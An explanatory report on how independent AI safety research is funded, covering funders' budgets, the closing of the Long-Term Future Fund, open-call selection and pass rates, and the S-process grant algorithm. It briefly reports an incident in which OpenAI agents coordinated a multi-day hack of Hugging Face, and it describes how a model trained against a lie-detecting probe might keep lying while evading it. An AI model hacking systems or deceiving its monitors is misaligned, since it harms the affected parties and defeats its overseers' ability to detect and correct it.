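# Funding independent AI safety research: how grants are judged, what computing small teams need, and what they release

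## Who does and who funds AI safety research outside the large labs

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse by people or through behavior their makers did not intend. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ many safety researchers. Some governments run their own safety institutes. Independent research is the work that individuals, nonprofits and university groups do, mostly with grants from foundations and rich donors.

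The smallest project is one person who needs living costs for six months. In about late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund was often the most obvious place for such people to apply, and one of its managers put a typical stipend at about $100,000 a year in *A qualitative case for LTFF*. Half a year costs a funder roughly $50,000 before any computing. Many applicants came from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and usually more than two-thirds of each cohort applied to the fund. A nonprofit of five to thirty people also has a payroll, an office and grants that it has to renew. In a university group, the professor usually has a salary already and needs funders to pay for students, staff and machines.

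In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $230,000 for research led by one person, David Lorell, $276,000 for the nonprofit Timaeus Research and $101,000 for a language-processing group at the University of Toronto (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Lorell's grant was to be paid to the charity Lightcone Infrastructure, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity accepts a grant on behalf of a person or project without charitable status, handles the payments and reporting, and usually keeps a fee. Another charity, Ashgro, is the recipient or part-recipient for eight entries on the 2025 list.

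Much of the technical work is on alignment or interpretability. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a team might train a model to be honest, then test whether it stays honest when lying would earn a better score. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The model uses these weights to turn input text into long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then into a prediction of the next piece of text. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that match something a person can name, such as a language or a false statement.

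The research a team can do depends on its access to models. Anyone who has a model's weights can read the activations, alter them and train the model further. Companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell API access instead. The researcher's program sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, and the researcher pays by the amount of text. This is enough to test how a model behaves, but most interpretability work requires the weights, so independent teams do it on models whose weights anyone may download.

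Companies with far more money already do safety research, so donors need a reason to fund more of it elsewhere. One reason is that companies neglect some useful questions. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving observed that nobody has much commercial incentive to produce reliable public data on AI progress, which its grantee Epoch AI helps to provide. It also credited another grantee, Redwood Research, with pioneering AI control, a set of safety measures meant to hold even if a model actively tries to subvert them. The UK's AI Security Institute now works on control too. Coefficient Giving chose these examples from its own successes, however, and companies might have done the same work without these grantees.

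Another reason is that outside teams can decide what to publish, within their funder's terms, whereas an employer can hold back a result that embarrasses it or helps a rival. Outside researchers may also be more comfortable dissenting, and people who hope for a job at an AI company may become less inclined to criticise it, as the Long-Term Future Fund's manager pointed out. In a recent example of outside scrutiny, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped to investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

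### The main funders

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly, tracks who pays for AI safety in its regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents working on AI safety, and a dash means Manifund gives no figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
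| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | — | $100m | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 |
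| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | 1 |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund (in 2025, Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | 1 |

Manifund says that many of these numbers are best guesses and that some money appears in more than one row, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund. The totals include policy work and training programmes as well as technical research.

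Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, spends mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its $409m total is the sum of the grants that two of its funds list publicly for 2025. Coefficient Giving itself reports committing $351m that year across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them). The two figures cover different sets of grants, and the public lists change as the funder adds or re-dates grants. The sources agree more closely for 2026, when Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1bn.

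The $35m figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund also matches the fund's own figures. It recommended $34.33m and expected to distribute $34.92m. About $9.7m of that was conditional on recipients raising matching money from other donors, and some of it went to causes other than AI, such as biosecurity.

The figures in other rows are less certain. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, gave its $200m target in hiring material that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100m is a maximum for all its areas of interest. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130m of grants under its AI resilience programme, and Manifund used that figure to estimate $250m for the year. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. Manifund cites private communications for the $40m expected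 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but its own grants database shows $25m for the fund's 2026 giving.

Even so, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the roughly $566m in the 2025 column. The remaining rows are not wholly separate from it, because Moskovitz is also paying $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and has put money into Lightcone Commons, a new platform for pooling donors' grants. Coefficient Giving has asked for other donors to correct its blind spots and admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants. Many of its leading grantees do not want any single source to supply most of their budget.

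Some of the money also comes from the companies under study. OpenAI supplied £5.6m of the £27m in the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs with partners. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI companies. In October 2026 it said that by default it would donate the shares to a malaria charity, to keep its AI policy grants separate from any financial interest.

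### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The Long-Term Future Fund, in the bottom row of the table, matters more to lone researchers than its size suggests. It began in 2017, when few other funders made grants in AI safety, as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the use of evidence to do the most good. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35m by the time it closed in August 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the announcement of its successor. The average grant was a little over $42,000. The public database lists only 700 of the grants, worth $30.6m.

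Its managers worked part-time and spent most of their hours on research, policy or running organisations. This was deliberate, because they believed that people who did such work would judge it better than full-time grantmakers could. They took applications all year and considered projects that larger funders thought too small or too odd.

The fund's managers had already discussed closing it in January 2022. According to its late-2024 appeal for donations, the fund needed well over $1m a year to do its job. A million dollars paid for about ten person-years, enough for perhaps five to ten people in training or changing career and two to five full-time independent researchers. Through 2024 the fund gave away $5m to $6m a year in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants, worth $1.2m.

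Coefficient Giving, by contrast, increased its funding over the same period. It committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351m in 2025, and $352m in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160m for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives one outgoing manager's reasons for closing the fund, and notes that colleagues might weigh them differently. Other funders had by then set up large programmes for technical research and for people changing career. The managers had other work that felt more useful to them, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons. Full-time grantmaking suits a stream of small applications, but it seemed to the author a poor way to develop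 deep judgement because it leaves little time for technical work or for building anything.

The author's remaining reason, which directly affects individual applicants, was that some of the grants they most wanted to make carried the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's parent charity. These were grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. A charity that pays a person has to satisfy itself that the money will serve a charitable purpose, whereas a charity receiving a grant has legal duties of its own. Most of the fund's grants caused no such trouble, but those that did took disproportionate time. The author began choosing projects according to what the parent charity could handle, and called this a reasonable trade-off for the charity but not one they wished to go on making.

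About $3.7m remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8m for existing applicants and similar projects, to be distributed mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and $0.9m to start the new fund. They retired the old name because they thought its track record belonged to the particular people who had built it, and that a new team had not earned it.

The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and still accepts applications through an open form. It plans to make most grants below $150,000, few above $300,000 and, for the foreseeable future, none above about $1m. Individuals remain eligible, and the Centre for Effective Altruism is working on the legal difficulties of funding them. Lundin's team expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the whole set. It has promised quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026. On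 1 November, nearly three months after the launch, none of the fund's grants had been made public.

### Is money scarce, or organisations?

The new fund's founders say that organisations able to use money are now scarcer than money. Opinion in the field has changed on this before. In about 2023, *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* described a sudden shortage of money that left the Long-Term Future Fund unable to pay for all the grants it wanted to make.

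The prospect of large AI fortunes has changed expectations about funding. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff (2026) cited the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% in OpenAI, worth some $220bn in May 2026, and the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff estimated that AI wealth could add $37bn to $100bn a year to intended giving, and expected much of the early spending to go towards managing the arrival of advanced AI. The argument is that donors giving at that scale run out of good places to put the money, because a $10m grant needs an organisation that can hire and supervise people. The field has plenty of courses and fellowships that train researchers but much less support for founding organisations, which takes time that later funding cannot make up.

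Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that the shortage is of people to make grants. He wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. His team had shifted towards spotting gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so it closed an open call for proposals to free up time.

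The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to reconcile with his experience. He could name five organisations able to use an extra $10m. The fund hires knowledgeable people for a month or two to allocate millions of dollars, and he argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop doing it if it does not.

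Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still have a gap in its budget because it wants other donors, because the extra work falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because nobody has had time to look at its latest plans. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. Useful places to spend money exist, but Coefficient Giving lacks the staff time to find the ones that meet its standard.

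Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, questioned whether there are too few grantmakers. He used rough figures of 1,400 people working in AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which does not look like an impossible load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the better comparison was with everyone who could join the field if funded. Nobody in the exchange had a firm count of either group. The Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement expressed doubt that evaluators' hours were the main limit and put more weight on noticing important ideas that others underrate.

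The forecast of a large increase in funding is also uncertain. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought that Ransohoff's figures could be far too high or far too low. In earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away about 1% to 1.5% a year, while the contributor took Ransohoff's estimates to imply roughly 10%. The sources claiming scarcity may also have had an interest in doing so, since Muehlhauser was hiring grantmakers and the Transformative AI Fund was raising money.

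This does little to help a person who needs $30,000. A grantmaker would have to make a thousand grants of that size to give away $30m, and its staff would have to review, decide on and pay each one. Large funders therefore tend not to make small grants. Coefficient Giving approved $10m for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, whereas the Transformative AI Fund, which exists to make small grants, says it normally replies in six to eight weeks but is currently slower.

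Funders that work in rounds can take longer still. Schmidt Sciences closed two AI safety calls in May 2026 with decisions due that summer, and had announced no awards by 1 November. Donors also wait to see whether somebody else will pay first, a habit that *Launching Lightspeed Grants* calls "donor-chicken". Some programmes are much quicker. BlueDot's small grants, for example, take five days on average. Applicants who miss out on the quicker grants and have no savings may take a safer job or start a PhD while waiting.

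A funding round in summer 2026 gives some idea of how scarce money is at this size. Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, had $1m to give and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money covered only 33, at an average of $30,303 each. This suggests that weak proposals were not the only reason so many went unfunded.

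## How program staff select proposals from an open call

Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to Manifund. In an open call, or request for proposals (RFP), the funder instead publishes the topics it wants to support, the sums it can offer and a way to apply, and its staff choose among the proposals they receive. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran a large call for technical safety research in early 2025. It planned to spend about $40m over five months and had more available if enough of the applications were good.

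To see how the real selection rules apply, suppose that two researchers proposed a lie detector. They want to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input and estimates whether the model's answer is false. They need $132,000 to work for six months on models whose weights anyone may download.

### From 300 words to a decision

Applicants to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) began with a 300-word expression of interest, enough for the question, the method and a few lines about themselves. Staff read these as they came in and aimed to answer each within two weeks. They invited some applicants to send a full proposal and asked others to revise and resubmit. The funder wanted to learn how much demand there was for such funding, so it encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant.

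A full proposal covered the research plan, the organisation, the timeline and the budget. Open Philanthropy expected most grants to fall between $50,000 and $5m. The written proposal and a short video call would probably be enough for a small grant, but staff wanted longer discussions about their main concerns for a large one. The lie detector is near the bottom of the range, so its authors could expect a single call.

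In Open Philanthropy's general account of its process, one member of staff, the investigator, builds the case for a grant by talking to the applicant, asking for documents and consulting other people, then writes up a view for colleagues to discuss. The process has since become shorter, and by 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving. It also expected to keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. The two researchers therefore have to persuade very few people, and a refusal would not necessarily mean that those people thought the work was bad.

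In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy at first promised a decision within about two months of the application. It later changed this to two months from the full proposal, which matters to someone without a salary. The process could then take about four months, with two weeks for the first reply, the recommended maximum of six weeks to write the proposal, and two months for the decision. Legal checks followed before any payment.

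Timing also affected a proposal's chances. Open Philanthropy dropped its July deadline for full proposals and kept considering them into August and September, but warned that it would become more selective as staff moved to other work.

Some of the rules could surprise a newcomer. Applicants in the "research expenses" category could request money for computing and data but not for salaries, so the two researchers would need a project grant. The funder also capped indirect costs (a host institution's charge for offices and administration) at 10% of direct costs. Many universities normally charge far more, and the funder suggested that some could avoid the problem by accepting the money as a gift.

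### How the list of topics steered applicants

The funder had influenced the outcome before anyone read a proposal. It divided the field into 21 research areas, starred its eight favourites, and put a dagger beside three for which it would set a high bar. It advised applicants with several ideas to avoid the dagger topics and, ideally, to choose a starred one.

Four of the eight stars went to the five areas of adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make a model behave safely and another tries to break it. Only one went to the seven areas of interpretability. Open Philanthropy explained that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not an objective ranking of what mattered most.

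Open Philanthropy's separate guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), gave most areas both eligibility criteria and a list of desirable extras. The starred interpretability area was "applications of white-box techniques". White-box methods use a model's weights or activations, whereas black-box methods use only its input and output text. The funder wanted researchers to try white-box methods on a practical task, such as changing how a model behaves or finding inputs that make it misbehave. To be eligible, a project had to compare the strongest available methods of both kinds.

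This condition was hard to meet because simpler methods often work better. The guide's example was work by Durmus and colleagues, who tried to reduce a model's bias with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into many parts that are easier to interpret. Adjusting some of those parts directly worked no better than rewording the prompt. The funder also welcomed projects that explained why a technique fails or turned their measurements into a benchmark for others.

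"Activation monitoring" had no mark, and the lie detector fits best there. Here too, the main condition was a fair comparison. If the researchers have plenty of labelled examples, the fair comparison is with a copy of the model fine-tuned (trained further) to classify the same examples. If labels are scarce, it is with a model prompted to classify them. A probe that does worse than the model it is compared with can still be useful if the two together do better than that model alone.

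Beyond its basic requirements, Open Philanthropy preferred probes that detect something about a model's output to those that only classify its input. It also wanted probes that keep working on data unlike their training data, and it was particularly interested in detecting falsehoods, since a good lie detector would help catch many other kinds of bad behavior. A probe trained and tested on the same set of trivia questions would meet few of these preferences.

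The researchers could also describe almost the same project as an application of white-box techniques, since the starred area included designing better probes among its examples. The star might then change the wording of their proposal more than the research.

For one of the dagger topics, designing a more transparent kind of language model, applicants had to plan to eventually build a model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small model with about 70 million parameters, and to show that theirs was easier to interpret. The funder told them that the topic had attracted more interest than its record of progress justified, and added that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals."

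### What the call funded

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a list of the awards or their total. One grant publicly linked to the call is $1.1m to Redwood Research for its collaborations with outside researchers on related projects, according to Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors. That is less than 3% of the planned $40m.

Without the number of applications and awards, outsiders cannot tell how selective the call was or whether proposals in the starred areas were more likely to be funded. The funder described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand, and other funders could have used the result.

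### Pass rates in the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more about its call, the Alignment Project. The first round opened in July 2025 with typical grants of £50,000 to £1m, according to the government's listing for *The Alignment Project*. Applicants sent an expression of interest, and AISI invited a shortlist to make full applications. The figures below come from AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

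| Stage | Applications | Successful | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | more than 800 | 101 | under 12.6% |
| Full application | 101 | 60 | 59.4% |
| Both stages | more than 800 | 60 | under 7.5% |

AISI gave the number of applications only as "800+", so the rates in the first and last rows are upper limits. At least 699 unsuccessful applicants failed at the first stage and 41 at the second, which means about 94% of rejections were based on the short application. A researcher with limited time should probably spend more of it on those first few hundred words than their length suggests.

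AISI assessed every expression of interest for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its proposal with a research sponsor, working on the execution plan, the budget and the theory of change (the steps by which the work is supposed to lead to its benefit). Expert reviewers assessed the finished proposals in depth. The proposals then went to a moderation board, a panel that in grantmaking usually reconciles the reviewers' scores.

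The sponsors' help may explain part of the high pass rate at the second stage. This help is valuable to people who have never written a proposal about alignment, and AISI invited researchers from other fields. But it also makes a finished proposal weaker evidence of how well applicants can plan by themselves.

The planned timetable left little time for the first stage, at which most applicants failed. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and *The Alignment Project* gave 17 September as the date for first-stage results. If AISI kept to that date, its staff had a week to review more than 800 submissions, except for any they had read before the deadline. Decisions were due by 19 November. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), though successful applicants may have heard earlier.

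A pass rate also depends on the money available. The project started with just over £15m and had £27m by the time of the February announcement, after new partners joined. AISI has since said that the first round awarded more than £27m to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. At that average, the original £15m would have paid for about 33 projects, and the overall pass rate would have been nearer 4% with the same applicants. But the February announcement described the £27m as money available, so the true average may be lower.

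It is also unclear from the figures how many of the 800 were serious contenders. The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winners from eight countries. Many applications may have been off topic or ineligible. In a smaller competition, the AI Safety Fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and gave them over $5m, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the calls covered narrower subjects, such as biosecurity and the testing of AI agents. At most 11% of the proposals were funded, which is not very different from the rate in the larger competition.

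The two researchers with the lie detector would face a further obstacle at AISI, which accepted applications only from academic institutions, registered nonprofits and companies. They don't belong to an organisation, so they would need a university or a charity to apply on their behalf.

AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000, has a similar restriction. According to AISI's *Grants*, it also normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, so the host has to cover salaries first.

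While applications were closed, AISI said in *Our priority research areas* that it planned to open a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026. It does not appear to have published any application numbers or awards for that round.

### Nominations and narrower calls

Reading 800 applications takes a lot of staff time, and some funders avoid it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does its own safety research, also runs a grant programme with $12m from Open Philanthropy. It has considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record because, according to *Grantmaking*, it had limited capacity to evaluate proposals. It planned to hold public calls later.

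A nomination saves the funder from sorting through weak applications, and it comes with an expert's opinion of both the person and the plan. But researchers can get one only if they know an expert or an expert has noticed their work. The newer of the lie detector's two authors, who had just finished a training programme, would probably have to rely on a mentor for a nomination. FAR.AI intends its programme for both academics and independent researchers, yet all four grants it lists went to people at universities (Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich), though four grants are too few to prove a bias.

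Schmidt Sciences, a science funder set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, let anyone apply but narrowed the subject. One of its 2026 calls offered $300,000 to $1m for one- to three-year projects on interpretability methods that detect or reduce deceptive behavior in AI models. Individuals and teams anywhere in the world could apply, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. The lie detector proposal fits the subject well, but its $132,000 budget is too small. The applicants would have to more than double it, perhaps by adding larger models and a second year, and then show that they could manage the bigger project.

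### Five questions about one proposal

Thinking Machines, an AI company that gives outside researchers access to models, judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, and how simple and general the method is, according to its *Safety Research Grants*. For projects that measure a model's abilities, it also considers whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to. Open Philanthropy judged proposals to its separate call for AI policy work on theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale, according to a summary of *Announcing Open Philanthropy’s AI governance and policy RFP*.

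Most of these terms relate to one of five questions. Would the result matter if the project succeeded? Can this team do it? Would the project happen without the grant? Is the budget credible? Could the work do harm? No funder uses exactly this list, but the lie detector team should be prepared to answer all five.

**Would it matter?** A good answer names a decision that the result would affect. For example, a company that already uses one AI model to monitor another could add the probe at little cost if it catches false answers that the monitor misses. The researchers could promise to measure how many more it catches at the same rate of false alarms, on kinds of question absent from its training. If it adds nothing, the company doesn't need to use it. A proposal that says only that deceptive AI is dangerous and interpretability may help gives an evaluator no reason to choose it, because the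 same is true of hundreds of other projects.

Open Philanthropy's staff saw many proposals fail to show that the team could do the work. Someone who appears to have been on the Open Philanthropy team listed common failings in reply to a question under the call's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. Applicants had not read the eligibility criteria, had not shown how their idea differed from earlier work or that they understood that work, or had not shown that they had done a machine-learning project before. The commenter advised people without experience to work with someone who had it.

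For the lie detector proposal, a list of online courses would be weak evidence of ability. A two-week pilot on one small model would be much stronger, even if the probe performed worse than a simple prompt, because it would show that the researchers can run the experiment and report a disappointing result. The less experienced of the two researchers should also name a supervisor and say how often they will meet.

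Program staff consider whether the work would happen without a grant. Applicants can help them judge this by citing the closest papers, explaining what those papers left untested and saying what they will do if they get no money. In a team of two, for example, one researcher might take a job while the other tests a single model in the evenings, so the grant would pay for the larger comparison. Claiming that nobody else is working on the problem is less convincing, because an evaluator who knows the field can probably name several groups that are.

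AISI's Challenge Fund explicitly asks for research that would not otherwise occur. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that gives grants for AI security work, says in its *Secure AI Grant* that commercial applicants should be ready to explain why they need a grant at all. Similarly, Open Philanthropy wanted research on models that do more of their reasoning in plain language to go further than companies already had a commercial reason to go.

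This question is the hardest of the five to answer well. If an idea is important and feasible, someone else is more likely to have had it too, so strong answers to the first two questions weaken the answer to this one. Evaluators can check what earlier papers did, but they mostly have to trust what applicants say about their other options.

**Is the budget credible?** The researchers' $132,000 budget covers $100,000 for two half-year salaries, $15,000 for computing and model access, $5,000 to pay people to check the data labels, and $12,000 for the charity that hosts them, which is exactly 10% of the direct costs. In a strong budget, the researchers would explain how many models and experiments the $15,000 covers and what they would drop if they received half the funding. A weak one would give only the total and a round figure for computing.

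For some of its more expensive topics, Open Philanthropy asked for separate estimates of the computing needed to test whether a method works at all and whether it can compete with existing methods. This is useful for planning any project because the funder can pay for the cheaper test first. Similarly, Foresight may pay longer or larger grants in instalments that depend on progress.

Program staff ask whether the work could do harm, and "this is safety research" is a poor answer. Suppose applicants propose a probe that detects when a model is lying, and a developer then trains a model until the probe stops flagging it. The model might become more honest, or it might go on giving false answers that the probe no longer detects. The applicants could offer to test how quickly the probe fails under such training, and recommend that developers use it only to check finished models. They should also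 say whether their data includes anything dangerous. Trivia questions are harmless, but questions about making weapons would need more care.

Published criteria offer applicants the least guidance on harm. Neither AISI's five shortlisting criteria nor the four from Thinking Machines mention it by name, although reviewers may well consider it under another heading. A paragraph about harm takes an applicant little effort to write.

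### Ideas that do not fit the list

A fixed list of topics can exclude good ideas that its writers haven't thought of. Open Philanthropy's list also drew criticism for leaving out well-known ones. When it posted the list on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, one commenter regretted how little of the list concerned alignment itself. Most of the areas were about testing models or about basic science that might be useful later.

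The commenter, who had worked on a training method intended to stop models from pursuing long-term schemes for reward, wanted more research on amplified oversight. In this approach, AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, for instance by debating each other, and developers use those judgments in training. The call invited researchers to test whether debate could withstand sabotage, but it had no area for training models with amplified oversight.

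The same commenter conceded that companies are better placed to do such work, because it often needs models close to the frontier and a lot of computing, and that a funder would get fewer papers for its money. The commenter still thought some universities and nonprofits should try, because together they are so much larger than the companies' research teams. Another participant doubted that ordinary work on these methods was a priority, because companies would adopt anything that made their models more useful. After a long exchange, that participant softened the objection and agreed that the list was missing some exciting kinds of debate research.

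Open Philanthropy does not seem to have answered in that discussion, but its call partly addressed the point. The funder expected to support some projects outside the 21 areas, while giving priority to those inside. The call also had an area for entirely new approaches to aligning AI systems much more capable than people, with grants of three or six months to develop an idea into a full proposal. But this was one of the three dagger topics, and applicants needed a strong record of progress in a difficult field.

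This caution is defensible, because evaluators who cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one may end up rewarding confidence or good writing, and the money could do more in areas they understand. But it can also keep their knowledge limited, as researchers learn what the funder likes and propose more of it, and the staff gain experience in the same areas as before. The stars also made the call a worse measure of demand, since applicants knew in advance which topics to favour.

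Staff who know a subject well can see when too many people are working on the same approach, and they can use the list of topics to encourage alternatives. Sparse autoencoders were the most widely studied way of finding meaningful patterns in activations, but Open Philanthropy said it was more likely to fund substantially different methods than small improvements to existing ones.

The Alignment Project started from two much broader questions: how to stop AI systems that attempt dangerous actions from carrying them out, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI funded work in fields including economics, learning theory and cognitive science. One team is applying the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Another is testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of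 model will result.

These ideas are unusual for the field, but they come from established researchers. The economics team includes named professors at Yale and MIT, the training method comes from a group at Stanford, and the third project AISI highlighted belongs to LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AISI naturally picked impressive examples, and the other 57 awards may include many newcomers. In both calls, though, a strong reputation could make up for an idea that reviewers found hard to judge, an advantage that an unknown researcher would lack.

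## How the S-process turns several evaluators' judgments into grants

An applicant to an open call has to convince the staff of a single funder. When a project appeals to several donors, it can go unfunded while they wait for one another. Investors want to fund a promising company early because early money buys a larger share, but donors get no share. If someone else pays for a project that a donor likes, the project still happens and the donor has more left for causes that nobody else supports. Donors therefore prefer to go last, as Lightcone Commons explains on its site.

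Donors also lack time to choose well. A round of grants may draw hundreds of applications, many on subjects the donor has never studied. The donor can ask an expert to choose, but two donors may trust different experts, and the experts may disagree about the projects.

The S-process deals with both difficulties in one calculation. The researcher Andrew Critch developed it with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The S stands for "simulation", because participants can see where the money would go under different assumptions before they commit any. Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, opened in July 2026 and offers a version of the process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

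### From opinions to grants

Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, estimate how much good another dollar would do at each project and how that amount falls as the project receives more. The first $50,000 might pay the only researcher, while the fifth $50,000 might pay for a larger office. These estimates form a curve for each project, called a marginal value function. Funders then draw the same kind of curve for each evaluator. A funder might want to follow one trusted evaluator's advice for the first $500,000, but consider that evaluator's later choices no better than another evaluator's first ones.

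A program then simulates spending the money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The evaluators take turns, and in each turn the program assigns some of one evaluator's money to the project where that evaluator values the next dollar most. As that project receives more money, the value of its next dollar falls, until it equals that of a second project. The program then funds both, keeping the value of their next dollars equal, until a third project matches them or the money runs out.

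When several funders want a project to have its next dollar, Lightcone Commons splits that dollar among them in proportion to their total budgets. A funder with a budget of b pays b/B of it, where B is the combined budget of the funders who still want the project to have more.

The first results are a draft. In the fund's 2023 round, the evaluators voted on which disagreements to discuss, changed their curves and ran the program again, until their inputs became final at the last meeting. Funders could still depart from the result. The process recommended $223,000 that year for a research group at MIT, but Tallinn had already decided to give the group $1m.

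This method can produce very different grants from averaging the evaluators' scores. Suppose that twelve evaluators have equal budgets and that each can afford only the projects they value at 5 or more per dollar. One evaluator gives project P a 10 and the rest give it 0, while all twelve give project Q a 3. Q has the higher average, 3 against less than 1, but P gets money and Q gets none. The fund intended this because it wanted to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so that a strange idea could be funded with a single strong supporter.

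The drawback is that nobody can vote against a project. Eleven evaluators who think P is harmful have the same effect on its grant as eleven who have never heard of it. They can try to change the champion's mind. The fund will also put an asterisk beside a grant in the published list for each evaluator who wants to disown it, though nobody asked for one in 2023.

### A worked example

Suppose funder A is giving away $2m and funder B is giving away $1m. Both rank project X first, but A wants it to have $100,000 and B wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so A pays $66,667 and B pays $33,333. A then moves on to other projects, and B pays the remaining $50,000 alone. B pays $83,333 in total, more than A, because B wanted X to have more. A still saves $33,333, since it would have paid the full $100,000 without B.

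The example now also includes the lie detector from the previous section, which needs $132,000, and an evaluator called Dana. The funders don't know enough to judge a lie detector, so they leave both projects to her and agree that she should direct $200,000. They split this sum as before, with $133,333 from A and $66,667 from B. Dana's opinions give the following order.

| Step | Project | Raises its total to | Value of each dollar | Running cost to Dana alone |
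|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | $60,000 | 10 | $60,000 |
| 2 | Lie detector | $66,000 | 8 | $126,000 |
| 3 | X | $150,000 | 5 | $216,000 |
| 4 | Lie detector | $132,000 | 4 | $282,000 |

Dana likes X best at first, but once X has $60,000, she would rather start funding the lie detector than give X more. Her $200,000 covers the first two steps and most of the third. X gets $134,000 and the lie detector gets $66,000, half its budget.

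Then a second evaluator, Evan, joins the round. He also has $200,000 to direct and wants X to have $150,000. Because their budgets are equal, he and Dana each pay $75,000 towards X. Dana puts her remaining $125,000 into the lie detector, which is now only $7,000 short. The lie detector gained $59,000 because Evan paid part of X's grant, even though nobody's opinion of the lie detector changed. For this reason, Lightcone Commons advises evaluators to write lists much longer than their own money would cover.

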